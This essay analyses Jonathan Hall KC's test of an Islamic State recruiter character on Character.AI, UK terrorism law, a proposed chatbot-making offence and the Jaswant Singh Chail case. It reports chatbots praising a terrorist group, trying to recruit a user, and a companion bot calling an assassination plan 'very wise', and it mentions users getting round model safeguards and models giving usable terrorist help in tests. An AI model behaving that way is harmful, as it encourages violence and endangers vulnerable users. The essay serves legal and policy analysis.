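# Jonathan Hall KC, the Islamic State chatbot on Character.AI, and the case for a new terrorism law

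## What Hall tested and what he reported

In January 2024 Jonathan Hall KC, a senior barrister who was then the United Kingdom's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, wrote in the Daily Telegraph about his conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. Users of the service create chatbot characters and talk to those made by other people. One character posed as a leader of Islamic State, a jihadist group banned in Britain as a terrorist organisation. Hall reported that it praised the group and tried to recruit him. A person who sent him such messages would have risked prosecution. Hall argued that because software had produced the messages, no one had committed an offence, and that new law would be needed if people kept training such bots.

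The article drew attention partly because assessing whether terrorism law works was Hall's job, and partly because of its timing. Only the year before, Parliament had passed the Online Safety Act, which makes online services deal with illegal content, and Hall was already calling it out of date. A court had also recently jailed Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle to kill Queen Elizabeth II after long exchanges with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. In the BBC's *Urgent need for terrorism AI laws, warns think tank*, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism, backed the call for legislation to keep up. The Labour Party, then in opposition, had announced that it would criminalise training AI to incite violence or radicalise vulnerable people.

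### The reviewer's office

The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation reports on how terrorism law operates and can recommend changes to it, but cannot make them. By law the reviewer must review the Terrorism Act 2000 every year, in a report that goes to the Home Secretary and then to Parliament. According to the reviewer's *about me* page, the reviewer works independently of government, has clearance to see secret material, and talks to ministers, intelligence chiefs, police, and people the police have stopped or detained. The post is part-time, and Hall continued to practise as a barrister.

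According to that page, articles and speeches are among the ordinary ways a reviewer informs public debate. Hall's Telegraph column was therefore a normal part of his role, but it was not one of his reports to Parliament. He did not give Parliament a detailed legal analysis until July 2025, and that analysis differs from the column in important ways. The page also notes that the reviewer has no power to investigate particular incidents. Hall had the same access to Character.AI as any member of the public, and his office gave him no means of finding out who had created the characters he encountered there.

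Hall was the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation from May 2019 until November 2026, and from February 2024 he was also the first reviewer of the law on state threats such as espionage. The Home Office's *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026) named Rupert Jones, a former Upper Tribunal judge, as his successor in both roles from 23 November 2026. Jones is the fifth person to review terrorism legislation. The government has asked the reviewer to examine section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2006, the offence of encouraging terrorism, and the reviewer's website now carries a request for views on it. Hall's argument about chatbots depends partly on this offence.

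### The characters and the conversations

Users can make a character on Character.AI without programming. According to Hwb, the Welsh Government's online platform for schools, a user chooses a name, a profile picture and a description, and other users can then talk to the character. The company supplies the language model, a program trained on large quantities of text, which generates replies that fit the creator's description and the conversation so far. The company, the creator and the person chatting therefore all shape what the character says, but none of them writes its replies in advance.

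Hall posed as an ordinary member of the public on the site and talked to several characters, some of which appeared to imitate other militant and extremist groups. Press reports focused on "Abu Mohammad al-Adna". *New laws required for AI-related terrorism, says UK government advisor* (DailyAI, 2024) contains the longest extracts from Hall's account of it. The character's profile presented it as a "senior leader of Islamic State". After trying to recruit Hall, it glorified the group, professed "total dedication and devotion" to it and said it was willing to give its "(virtual) life" for the cause, the bracketed word being Hall's ironic addition.

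He also created an Osama bin Laden character on the service, which by his account had an "unbounded enthusiasm" for terrorism, and quickly deleted it. Ten months later he discussed the episode in *Generative AI, Drones, and Terrorism* (2024), a speech he gave in London as Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. He said that making the bot had been "very easy" and that he suspected no amount of regulation of the large companies that build the underlying models could have stopped him. He argued that those companies mostly accept the need for safety standards, but that smaller firms and users can modify or get round the models' safeguards.

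Hall found the al-Adna bot on Character.AI, where a stranger had made it and left it open to the public. He created the bin Laden bot himself, which shows that the service did not prevent a user from naming a bot after one of the best-known terrorists in history. Its enthusiastic replies about terrorism are less informative, because Hall had chosen its role.

### The claims in the article

Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, first claimed that only human beings can commit terrorism offences. A chatbot is not a legal person and has no intentions of the kind that matter in criminal law, so words that might be criminal from a human recruiter are no crime when a model generates them. This was still his main concern in the October 2024 speech, where he set out seven ways in which generative AI (systems that produce new text, images or sound) might contribute to terrorism.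 He said radicalisation by chatbot worried him most because Parliament wrote the laws against terrorist speech with human speakers in mind.

Even if the bot cannot be guilty, some person connected with it might be, but Hall's second claim was that it is hard to identify anyone who could be legally responsible for what a chatbot generates. He added a separate, practical difficulty, that "investigating and prosecuting anonymous users is always hard". Learning the name of al-Adna's creator would solve the practical problem, but a prosecutor would still have to show that writing a character's profile makes someone legally responsible for sentences the model later generated for someone else.

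Press accounts put this more firmly than the words they quoted. The BBC reported Hall as saying that no crime had been committed under current law because no human had generated the messages. In the sentence it quoted from the article, Hall wrote only that a responsible person is hard to identify, so there might still be one. Which version is right depends on the wording of the individual offences, which Hall went through in his 2025 report.

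Hall's third claim was that the Online Safety Act is "laudable" but "unsuited" to generative AI. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, he reasoned that the bots considered in the Act have "pre-scripted responses" that remain under human control, whereas a language model composes its answers as it goes. The person who wrote a scripted bot's lines is the obvious one to hold responsible for them, but nobody wrote al-Adna's declarations of loyalty. Whether the Act is as badly suited to chatbots as Hall suggested has since become a question for Ofcom, the regulator that enforces it, and for ministers.

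Hall's call for legislation was conditional. He wrote that new laws "will be needed" if "malicious or misguided individuals persist in training terrorist chatbots". Pearson (2024), *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots*, quotes the sentence in full, but its title leaves out the condition, as does DailyAI's. The BBC's headline similarly said that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, warned of an urgent need for new laws. In its statement, however, the institute asked the government to urgently consider AI-specific legislation if AI companies could not show that they had invested enough in safety.

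The headlines had some basis in the article. Hall wrote, without qualification, that the law must be able to deter the most cynical or reckless online conduct, and that in the worst cases it must reach "behind the curtain" to the large technology companies. He wanted terrorism and online safety laws updated to do this, and suggested sanctions for both the people who create radicalising chatbots and the companies that host them. He was more guarded in predicting when new legislation would become necessary.

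It is hard to say how guarded Hall's call for new laws was. The passages quoted in the press set no threshold for persistence, such as a number of bots or proof that an extremist group had made one. "Misguided" is also broad enough to include a teenager who builds an Islamic State character as a joke. Hall thought something like this probably explained the bots he had met, and wrote that their makers were likely to be experimenting or trying to shock, and possibly aiming at satire. On that view, he had found misguided people but no clear case of a malicious one.

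### The company's reply and its terms of service

Character.AI told the Telegraph that its technology was not perfect and was still evolving, but that "hate speech and extremism are both forbidden by our terms of service" and its products should never produce responses that encourage users to harm others. It told the BBC that what Hall had described was unfortunate and did not reflect the kind of platform it was trying to build. It said that it trained its models to favour safe responses, that users could flag content that broke the terms, and that it was committed to acting promptly on those reports.

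Pearson reported that Hall had already read the terms and objected that their ban on promoting terrorism or violent extremism applied to what human users submitted, not to what the bots generated. This doesn't quite contradict the company. Terms of service are a contract between a company and its users, so a rule against extremism can forbid a user to write an extremist profile but cannot bind the model that answers in character.

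The rest of the company's statement fits Hall's reading fairly well. The company described what its products "should never" generate and how it sought to train its models. Those are design aims, and a user who receives an extremist reply cannot treat them as a promise. However, in the fuller version that DailyAI printed, the company said its training was meant to prevent "responses that go against our terms of service". This suggests that it judged the bots' output by those terms, regardless of whom the contract said they bound.

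On either reading, the safeguards had not worked. A human had submitted the text of al-Adna's profile, so even the narrow rule Hall described arguably covered it, yet Hall still found the character. Flagging depends on users who object, and someone looking for an Islamic State leader to talk to may not report the character. The press reports do not record whether the company removed al-Adna after Hall wrote about it.

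### How much the test can show

Hall's test showed that around the beginning of 2024 a member of the public could open Character.AI and find a character, presented as an Islamic State leader, that praised the group and tried to recruit the user. This strongly supports the argument that there is a gap in the law, because a lawyer needs only one realistic example of conduct that the law doesn't cover. Whether Parliament should fill the gap depends on further facts that a handful of conversations could not establish.

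Hall did not measure how common such bots were, though other people came across similar ones. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that assesses technology for families, reports that a number of fascist "hatebots" appeared on the platform in 2023, many of them based on Adolf Hitler and Saddam Hussein, and that the company removed the ones the press had identified. Nearly two years after Hall's test, Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, described talking to a Character.AI bot modelled on the fascist philosopher Julius Evola, which recommended an Australian neo-Nazi group as a place to begin. Another, built around a far-right meme, praised a Nordic neo-Nazi movement while disavowing violence. These examples make it unlikely that al-Adna was an isolated case, but they don't show what share of the platform's bots were extremist. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue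 told the BBC in 2024 that its monitoring showed extremist organisations making "relatively limited" use of generative AI.

It is also unclear who made the bots and why. Allen, who calls Hall's experiment "crude but telling", thinks that someone made al-Adna for satirical or edgy reasons, and found no evidence that genuine extremists were behind the later bots either. Some were plainly jokes, such as a character with a garbled version of the Christchurch mosque attacker's name that announced it was a thermal camera from the future and exploded into glitter. But a bot made as a joke can have the same profile text as one made to recruit, and a model told to play an Islamic State leader will tend to do so whatever its creator intended, so the replies Hall received are poor evidence of why the bots were made.

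The test also could not measure persuasion, because Hall was probing the system and was in no danger of joining Islamic State. A chatbot's output depends heavily on what the user types, and the press reports quote the character's answers without Hall's messages, so a reader cannot tell how much prompting al-Adna needed before it began to recruit. Allen points out that people would also have to seek out such a character before it could influence them. Hall did not claim to have shown an effect. In the October 2024 speech, he said he was working on an "as yet unproven assumption" that terrorist words and images cause terrorist harm in the real world, though he thought the attacks inspired by footage of the Christchurch killings supported it.

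## Why terrorism offences miss the chatbot, and the offence proposed

Hall's column did not make clear whether no one was legally responsible for al-Adna's messages or whether the responsible person was merely hard to find. Eighteen months later, he gave Parliament a fuller answer in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025). In an annex on generative AI, he tested the existing offences against each way he thought terrorists might use the technology. He found the law adequate for AI that helps someone plan an attack, and saw no good reason to widen the propaganda offences. He considered radicalisation by chatbot the most difficult topic legally.

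A person can commit a terrorism offence with words that a machine composed. The difficulty arises when no person does anything with the words except read them. A different account spread after the column. Computing's *Think tank urges new terrorism laws to combat AI-driven radicalisation*, a trade press report from January 2024, stated that UK law does not treat AI-generated messages as criminal because no human wrote them, which is wrong as a general rule.

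### What the offences already cover

Hall gives the name "documentary offences" to five crimes that people commit with words or images. Two are in the Terrorism Act 2006 and three in the Terrorism Act 2000:

- Section 1 of the 2006 Act forbids publishing a statement that a reasonable person is likely to understand as encouraging the public to commit, prepare or instigate terrorism, if the publisher intends that effect or is reckless about it.
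- Section 2 of the 2006 Act forbids distributing a publication that encourages terrorism or is useful for it, or giving others access to one, again with intention or recklessness.
- Section 12(1) of the 2000 Act forbids inviting support for a proscribed organisation, meaning a group banned under that Act, where the support goes beyond money or property.
- Section 12(1A) of the 2000 Act forbids expressing an opinion or belief that supports such a group, while reckless about whether this will encourage the people addressed to support it.
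- Section 13 of the 2000 Act forbids displaying an article in public, such as a flag, or publishing an image of one, in a way that arouses reasonable suspicion of membership or support.

The maximum sentence is 15 years for the 2006 Act offences, 14 years for those in section 12 and six months for section 13. Hall stresses that together these offences cover only a small part of what terrorist groups put out. Under section 1, a statement must encourage people to commit acts of terrorism, and making them sympathetic to the cause is not enough. Pictures of atrocities and branded propaganda often fall outside all five offences.

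Suppose a man copies al-Adna's messages into a public post as his own. He has tried to recruit for Islamic State, which may fall under section 12(1), and has praised it, which may fall under section 12(1A). If the post also glorifies attacks as an example to follow, section 1 may apply. Hall treats a user who adopts a chatbot's propaganda and passes it on like any other propagandist, even though a model composed the text. Using AI to translate an al-Qaeda magazine for circulation is also an offence under section 2, and section 13 covers images "produced by any means". Newspapers printed some of al-Adna's declarations in January 2024, but section 1 provides a defence for a publisher who did not intend to encourage terrorism and clearly did not endorse the statement.

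Existing law also covers a model built to help people plan attacks. Under section 5 of the 2006 Act, a person who prepares to commit terrorism, or to help someone else commit it, faces up to life imprisonment. Hall concluded that this includes creating or distributing a model for that purpose. Even without such an intention, a person who possesses a specially adapted model may break section 58 of the 2000 Act, which forbids possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Section 58 already covers an electronic key that gives access to useful information, and Hall compared the model to such a key. But he thought it could be difficult to prove that someone who only uses a model over the internet possesses it.

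### A private conversation with al-Adna

Now suppose al-Adna sends the same messages to one user, who reads them and shows them to nobody. Hall calls this a closed loop. The bot cannot be guilty of anything. Hall compares generative AI to a "wicked child", able to do harm but below the age of criminal responsibility, so a court must look for a responsible adult among the many people who helped raise it.

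The user has committed no documentary offence, however inflammatory the prompts. It is not a crime to urge a chatbot to commit terrorism or to invite it to support Islamic State. The replies reach no one else, so the user has not published or distributed them. Hall concluded that terrorism legislation leaves such a conversation "entirely unrestricted" unless the user begins preparing an attack or obtains instructional material. Jaswant Singh Chail's exchanges with his chatbot were also private, but he went on to act, and a court sentenced him for treason.

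Hall concluded that none of the five offences could be used against a person who creates or trains a terrorist chatbot, even though Al-Adna's maker is a more promising defendant. Under section 1, the maker does not appear to be the publisher of what the model later generates. Section 2 covers anyone who provides a service through which others can obtain or read a terrorist publication, but Hall takes this to mean a publication that already exists. Training a model to praise a banned group is not itself an invitation to support the group or an expression of opinion. Section 5 does not apply either, because encouraging terrorism is not an "act of terrorism" that someone could be preparing for.

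Hall's view of section 2 rests on context, and the wording leaves some room for argument. The Act's definition of a record includes a temporary one created electronically, so a prosecutor could argue that each reply becomes a publication when the model generates it. But the prosecutor would still have to prove that the chatbot's maker intended, or was reckless about, the effect of text he had never seen.

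The character's profile is a separate matter because a person wrote it and left it open to the public. If a profile urged readers to support Islamic State or displayed the group's flag, its author could be charged under section 12 or 13 without any argument about AI. But the words quoted from al-Adna's profile only describe a character.

That leaves the platform, which supplies the model and delivers each reply. Hall thought creating a general-purpose model without enough safeguards was too remote from terrorist harm to justify criminal liability for terrorism. He also considered whether a model's creators might have a duty to step in if they learned of misuse. In *R v Miller*, a 1982 case about a fire started by a dropped cigarette, the House of Lords held that people who create a danger must act to counter it. Hall found no precedent for applying this duty to someone who helps others produce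 speech, such as the seller of a word-processing program, and thought it "highly doubtful" that the duty applied to the creators of AI.

Police can also give notice under section 3 of the Terrorism Act 2006 requiring a person to take down unlawful terrorist material online. Someone who fails to comply within two working days, without a reasonable excuse, counts as endorsing the material and so loses a defence to the offences in sections 1 and 2. The prosecution must still prove the offence, including the person's state of mind.

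### Bots that post to many people

A bot that comments on other people's posts on X or Telegram does reach the public, but the prosecution would still have to prove the state of mind of the person prompting it. Sections 1 and 2 require intention or recklessness about encouraging terrorism, and Hall thought this impossible to prove unless the prosecution could show that the person could predict what the bot would say. Section 12 does not require publication, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the defendant was inviting support, or expressing an opinion, through a machine whose words he did not know in advance.

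The seriousness of this obstacle depends on the prompt. Someone who asks a bot for its view of the news may be surprised by a tribute to Islamic State, but someone who asks for a recruitment post can hardly claim to be surprised by the result. Hall gives the example of a user who professes love for Hamas and asks a chatbot to show the group's flag for online friends to see. He thought section 13 could apply there, if a court considered the user responsible for publishing the image.

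Since Hall's report, the UK Supreme Court has clarified section 12(1A) in *R v ABJ; R v BDN* (2026), a case about a speech and a placard concerning Hamas that did not involve AI. The court held that, to commit the offence, speakers must know that the opinion they express supports the organisation, and must intend the people they address to read or hear it. They must also be aware of a risk of encouraging support, and it must be unreasonable to take that risk. They need not know who the individual listeners are, so a person addressing a crowd directs the words to everyone in it.

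The ruling could help a prosecutor with one part of a chatbot case, because a maker who opens a character to the public may well intend strangers to read its replies. It helps less with authorship. The prosecution would still have to persuade a jury that the maker had "expressed" an opinion that a model generated later, in answer to someone else's question, and had known that the opinion was supportive.

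### Encouraging or assisting a crime

Criminal law can also punish people who help others to offend. Under section 44 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person commits an offence by doing something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime, intending to encourage or assist it. Section 45 covers a person who believes that the crime will take place and that the act will encourage or assist it. The crime need not happen. Hall gives the example of someone who passes on a chatbot to help another person generate bomb instructions. The supplier is guilty even if the recipient never generates any.

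The act must still be capable of assisting a crime. The bomb-making chatbot qualifies because possessing such instructions is an offence. In a closed loop between a user and al-Adna, neither commits a documentary offence, so the maker has not assisted one. Hall accepted that this would be so even if the maker had designed the bot specifically to radicalise lonely individuals. The strongest argument for a new law is that the maker could, without committing any of the offences Hall considered, intend and cause exactly the harm that Parliament feared when it outlawed the encouragement of terrorism.

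The argument is strongest for a bot that spreads support for a group, and more open to question for one built to make its users act. Belonging to Islamic State is an offence under section 11 of the Terrorism Act 2000, and an attack would be a crime under many laws. A maker who intended users to join the group or to kill for it would arguably be encouraging those crimes, whatever the legal status of the conversation. Hall does not explore this route. Prosecutors would have to prove a serious intention, which someone who made al-Adna as a joke would not have had.

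The 2007 Act is not much better suited to bots that post in public. It applies mainly to people who encourage or assist the offender directly, and someone who trains a model that a stranger later hosts may have no link to the eventual user. Section 44 also requires an intention to assist one of the narrow documentary offences, and under the Act, foreseeing a result is not enough to prove intent.

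Section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 requires only belief, but Parliament excluded several offences from it, partly because punishing people who assist an early-stage offence would extend the law to conduct far removed from any actual attack. The exclusions, listed in Schedule 3, include the offences in sections 1 (encouragement of terrorism) and 2 of the Terrorism Act 2006. (Hall's report once misprints the Act for both sections as the Terrorism Act 2000.) Sections 12 and 13 of the 2000 Act are not excluded, an inconsistency Hall found hard to understand. He recommended simplifying the 2007 Act and reviewing the exclusions, but neither change would create an underlying offence in a closed loop.

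### An offence of making the tool

Parliament could avoid the search for an underlying crime by making it an offence to build the bot. The Labour Party had proposed this before Hall's test. In a speech in July 2023, about six months before the column, Yvette Cooper, then shadow home secretary, promised to "criminalise those who purposefully train chatbots to spout terrorist material", according to the BBC's *Labour outlines law to ban training AI chatbot to spread terror*. The Independent reported that she would describe the change as closing a "loophole".

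The Institute for Strategic Dialogue joined the call for new laws in January 2024. It told the BBC that the Online Safety Act dealt mainly with risks from social media platforms, and that extremists tend to be early adopters of new technology. Its notice of the interview, *Generative AI advances shows clear need for laws to keep up* (2024), presents the call as a response to Hall's experiment. The institute's quoted remarks were about AI legislation in general, whereas Labour had named a specific crime.

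Hall's 2025 report supplied a legal model for such a crime: section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which applies to hacking tools. It is an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply an article, which can be a program or data, intending that someone will use it for hacking. It is also an offence to supply an article believing that it is likely to be used for hacking, or to obtain one for that purpose. The maximum sentence is two years. The offence can be complete as soon as the tool exists, so a prosecutor does not have to find a hacker who used it.

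A similar offence for chatbots would cover the maker of al-Adna without requiring evidence about its users. Hall saw possible benefits in acting early, because the internet had already revealed many isolated people, including children, who might be especially vulnerable to one-to-one radicalisation. Even if prosecutions were unlikely, he thought a new offence would send technology companies a powerful signal that terrorist chatbots should not be available to the public. In his October 2024 speech as Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, he had urged lawmakers to be ready to legislate quickly against "harmful precursor behaviour".

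Hall did not want the offence to cover everyone involved in producing a model. He considered suppliers of computing power and makers of general-purpose models too remote. He saw better candidates in people who supplied training data tailored to terrorism, built a model designed to generate terrorist content, or used a chatbot-creation platform such as Character.AI to make terrorist characters. This proposal is narrower than the column's, which had also targeted the large technology companies.

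### Drafting problems and the turn to hatred

Hall first considered copying section 3A closely. The offence would apply to anyone who made, supplied or even accessed an AI system intending it to generate a statement that encouraged terrorism or supported a banned group. He rejected this as too broad because it would cover a satirist, since the offence depended on what the program generated, regardless of the likely effect on anyone. It might also have covered Hall's own bin Laden character.

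The same wording would put the makers of general models at legal risk. In English criminal law, a person who is virtually certain that an act will have a particular result can count as intending that result. A company with millions of users may be virtually certain that some will generate terrorist content, just as the developer of a word processor may be certain that someone will type it.

A narrower version would apply only to a program designed to generate such statements, where the defendant knew of that design and intended or believed that other people would use it for that purpose. This would protect the makers of general models, but it might not protect satirists, who may know that a character will praise Islamic State to anyone who opens it. Hall called this version "more acceptable" but foresaw "immense difficulties" of proof. Because the documentary offences are so narrow, a prosecutor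 would have to show that the maker designed the bot to encourage acts of terrorism or to support a banned group, and most extremist talk does neither.

He also advised against the alternative of extending section 5 of the 2006 Act to people who prepare to encourage terrorism. Almost any conduct can count as preparation, so a person could then commit a terrorism offence by sharpening a pencil, intending to write an unlawful placard.

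Hall came to prefer an offence of making or supplying a program specifically designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexuality. He thought this would be easier to prove, and that hatred of Jews, Muslims, Black people or gay people probably underlies most terrorist propaganda. It would also spare the makers of such programs a terrorism conviction, which can bring stricter release rules and further legal obligations after prison. Hall would generally reserve those measures for people who need special risk management. The report's summary recommends only that the government consider such an offence, and Hall doubted that there was yet much evidence it was needed.

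Legislators have since taken up the tool-based approach, but for a different harm. Hall noted in *Online Safety Act 2.0* (2026) that the Crime and Policing Bill contained such an offence, but only for possessing generators of child sexual abuse images. That offence is easier to define because these images are illegal whoever sees them, whereas a sentence about Islamic State may be propaganda or journalism depending on the setting. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is now examining the encouragement offence in section 1, and could return to the question of speech. The review's *Terms of Reference* (2026) include how the offence should operate online and whether it needs amendment.

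The hatred-based offence fits Hall's original example rather poorly, because the lines quoted from al-Adna praise Islamic State but attack no racial or religious group. A prosecutor could argue that a convincing Islamic State leader will eventually preach hatred of other faiths, but would have to prove that the maker designed the character to stir up that hatred. This would probably be easier to prove with the Hitler chatbots that appeared on the same platform in 2023.

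## The case against a new terrorism offence

Hall set out the arguments against legislating in his 2025 annex before he examined any particular offence. The first, which he called plausible, was that generative AI is just another technology, and terrorists will exploit it as they have exploited vans. On this view, Parliament would have no basis for extending the law to purely theoretical uses without evidence that the current law is inadequate. The absence of attacks enabled by generative AI could even suggest that the whole issue is overblown.

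### Objections of principle

A chatbot's maker may be too remote from any attack to deserve punishment for it. Before al-Adna's maker could contribute to an attack, a stranger would have to find the character, get it to start recruiting, believe what it generated and decide to act. Hall also observed that people generate a great deal of harmful content online but little terrorism results, so much of the worst AI-generated material may have no bad effect.

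The argument that a chatbot's maker is too remote from any attack is stronger for a careless maker than for a malicious one. Terrorism law already applies well before an attack, and a person can commit the section 1 encouragement offence even if their statement encourages nobody. Someone who builds a bot to recruit for Islamic State has much the same purpose as someone who writes a recruiting leaflet, although the bot's maker, unlike the leaflet's author, may not know what it will say.

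Hall thought that free expression should also give lawmakers "major pause for thought". Existing offences impose no general duty on speakers to keep quiet because a listener might commit a crime. His example was Darren Osborne, who murdered a worshipper at Finsbury Park Mosque in 2017 and had been obsessed with a BBC programme about grooming gangs. The BBC was not liable and had no legal duty to consider that a viewer might react this way.

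The BBC did not want anyone to attack a mosque, so the example gives little reason to protect someone who makes a bot hoping that its users will turn to violence, though it gives more reason to protect satirists and novelists. Hall accepted that AI output may have less intrinsic value than original human speech, and asked whether the usual safeguards should protect "the purely synthetic ramblings of bots" at all. But people also use generative AI to express themselves and find information. It can help someone with poor literacy deal with officials, or translate material that a reader could not otherwise understand.

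Enforcement would be difficult. Many of the people who build and distribute AI systems are overseas, and a maker in Britain may be anonymous. Many terrorism offences apply to conduct abroad, but that would not help British police arrest a foreign programmer. Hall also noted the risk of criminalising foreign nationals in their own countries. He doubted that a new offence would help police much within the UK either, because he assumed that if they detected a terrorist "bot farm" there, the people running it would probably be involved in other terrorist offending.

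The offence might also frighten legitimate developers. Hall compared them with aid organisations, whose work can suffer because people fear breaking terrorism and sanctions laws. Programmers might similarly avoid useful research or leave the UK. The technology might also soon make the law redundant. Hall used a test from David Goddard, a New Zealand judge, who suggests imagining that a proposed law has gone wrong and asking how. For a terrorism law on AI, Hall's two main answers were that nobody could enforce it and that it had scared off researchers and investors. A broad offence would make both problems more likely than one confined to programs specifically designed for terrorism or hatred.

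Opponents could also point to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which moved much of the criminal liability away from the drivers of autonomous vehicles and made the providers of self-driving systems responsible for safety. The comparison suggests that regulating AI companies would work better than prosecuting individuals.

Hall added his own objection, based on fair labelling, the principle that the name of an offence should match what the offender did. A person can rarely be a terrorist by failing to act, although failing to warn the police of an imminent attack is an offence. Hall concluded that this appeared to rule out terrorism liability for merely failing to prevent an AI system from generating terrorist content. His reasoning protects a company with poor safeguards, but not someone who deliberately builds a chatbot to recruit terrorists.

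Hall's main reply to these objections was that the internet had changed terrorism and Parliament had been slow to respond. It passed the Online Safety Act many years after the internet's harms became apparent, so on this view it should address the risks of generative AI now. Hall also pointed out that the Act defines terrorism content by reference to terrorism offences, so if those offences do not cover a chatbot's output, the Act might not cover it either.

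The history of the internet supports acting early more strongly than it supports creating a crime. When Parliament eventually legislated for online safety, it relied heavily on duties for companies, the approach many opponents of a new terrorism offence would prefer.

### Hall's finding on need

Hall did not think that the gap he had found in terrorism law by itself justified a new offence. He knew of no chatbot designed for terrorist radicalisation, and he found "little evidence that new laws are needed to address an existing problem".

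Although Hall had used the al-Adna chatbot himself, he described the terrorist chatbots then available as models presented as fun and satirical, which would promote terrorism if a user asked the right questions. He thought the user's questions mattered far more than the character's name, and remarked that an Osama bin Laden bot will give a lemon sponge recipe if asked. Eighteen months after his Telegraph column, he still could not point to anyone who had made a terrorist chatbot for malicious reasons.

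Hall nevertheless saw a possible benefit in "getting ahead of the curve", or at least in working out how Parliament could adapt the law if it ever had to. The isolated people he worried about might confide in a bot that is patient, friendly and always available, with nobody else to disagree. Whether to legislate early depends partly on how likely this is, and Hall had one real case as evidence.

### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

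Jaswant Singh Chail was 19 when he entered the private grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow. He told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen, and dropped the weapon when ordered to. Earlier that month he had joined Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, and made one called Sarai. He exchanged more than 5,000 messages with it, according to a BBC report by Singleton, Gerken and McMahon (2023).

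The judge recounted some of these exchanges (Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*). Chail told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked if it still loved him. When he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, the bot replied "That's very wise", as Hall quotes it. It later reassured him when he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned. On Christmas Eve he wrote that he would die the next day. Sarai replied that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

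The chatbot, Sarai, can't have given Chail the idea of killing the Queen, though it might have strengthened his resolve. Hilliard found that Chail had the idea earlier in 2021, before he became mentally ill. He had applied for jobs in the police and armed forces partly to get close to the royal family, and wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British troops killed Indian civilians. He bought the crossbow in November and created Sarai on 2 December.

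Two of the three psychiatrists in the case thought the chatbot might have influenced Chail. One, who was treating him, told the court that his loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts would have made him particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to have given. The other, whom the prosecution had instructed, disagreed with much of the diagnosis but thought the chatbot's supportive programming might have reinforced Chail's intentions. Chail himself said that the prospect of joining Sarai in the afterlife was "quite a big motivating factor".

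Sarai also seems to have contributed to his surrender. On 11 December, when Chail said he would probably die, the bot replied that his purpose was to live. He told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, realised that he was not a killer and gave himself up. Hilliard accepted that this was why Chail abandoned the plan.

The judge, Hilliard, concluded that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day and believed, delusionally, that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot, Sarai. He did not find that Sarai had caused the crime, and he considered Chail's responsibility still significant. Chail had pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the sovereign, under the Treason Act 1842, and to having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years' custody, including 44 months for the treason offence, with a further five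 years on licence. Chail was to stay in Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, until he was well enough to move to prison.

Chail's case shows that a companion bot can respond approvingly to a murder plan, but it is a poor argument for the offence Hall had in mind. Prosecutors had enough other law to use against Chail without charging him under the Terrorism Acts. An offence of making a terrorist chatbot would have added little, because Chail had created Sarai himself, as a girlfriend, and nobody had designed it to promote terrorism or stir up hatred.

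### Planning cases since 2025

Hall wrote that Chail's case was the only one he knew of worldwide in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed attack planning. By December 2025 this was out of date. Allen listed several cases in which extremists had consulted generative AI while preparing attacks, including a foiled plot in Singapore, a mass stabbing at a school in Finland and the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reported that Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, had found that a group aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT for research before the deadly Red Fort explosion in New Delhi in November 2025.

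The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute, reviewed such cases in October 2026. In its paper *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, Thomas Renard and colleagues counted at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, and analysed twelve violent plots that chatbots had supported. They studied the practical help that AI gave, so their count does not show how many of the plotters, if any, had acquired their beliefs from a chatbot.

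Tests of AI models have also concentrated on planning. In July 2026 the German broadcaster DW reported that Tech Against Terrorism had sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist uses. About 32% of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reported that by October the organisation had tested more than 130 systems, and 60% had failed its safety assessments. The first percentage is a share of requests and the second a share of systems, so they don't show that models became less safe between July and October.

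These findings are serious, but they do little to support a new offence for chatbot makers, because existing law already covers the use of AI to plan attacks. The gap Hall saw was in the law on persuasion, where few new cases are known. When Allen wrote, Chail's was still the only confirmed case of a chatbot helping someone to radicalise himself towards political violence, although a case involving a radicalised youth was before the French courts.

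### Whether chatbots persuade people

Allen concluded that terrorist chatbots are "more a spectre than a reality". He thought that a capable terrorist group, and possibly a lone extremist, could make one. Criminals have already built chatbots for fraud and hacking, and a man in Massachusetts used chatbots that impersonated one of his victims as part of a stalking campaign. But Allen was not convinced that chatbots would recruit people on a large scale or survive attempts by platforms and authorities to remove them. He also criticised Hall for treating the popularity of "sex-chatbots" as a warning about terrorist ones, since a taste for artificial romance differs from a taste for extremism. He still advised policymakers to consider whether the law needed reform.

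Hall suggested that some terrorist groups would not want to rely on a bot for ideologically correct propaganda, and that groups such as al-Qaeda, which value authentic messages from senior leaders, might avoid AI-generated material.

Gareth Mott, a research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank, was interviewed about Hall's column in January 2024 for The Naked Scientists' *AI chatbots found to endorse terrorism*. He doubted that people would widely adopt chatbots for radicalisation, though he acknowledged reports that some had used them this way. He said a determined user could probably push a model into producing extremist content, but he thought this reflected more on the user than on the system. Without a chatbot, the same person might turn to pamphlets or like-minded friends. He therefore thought it more apt for the criminal law to focus on the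 user.

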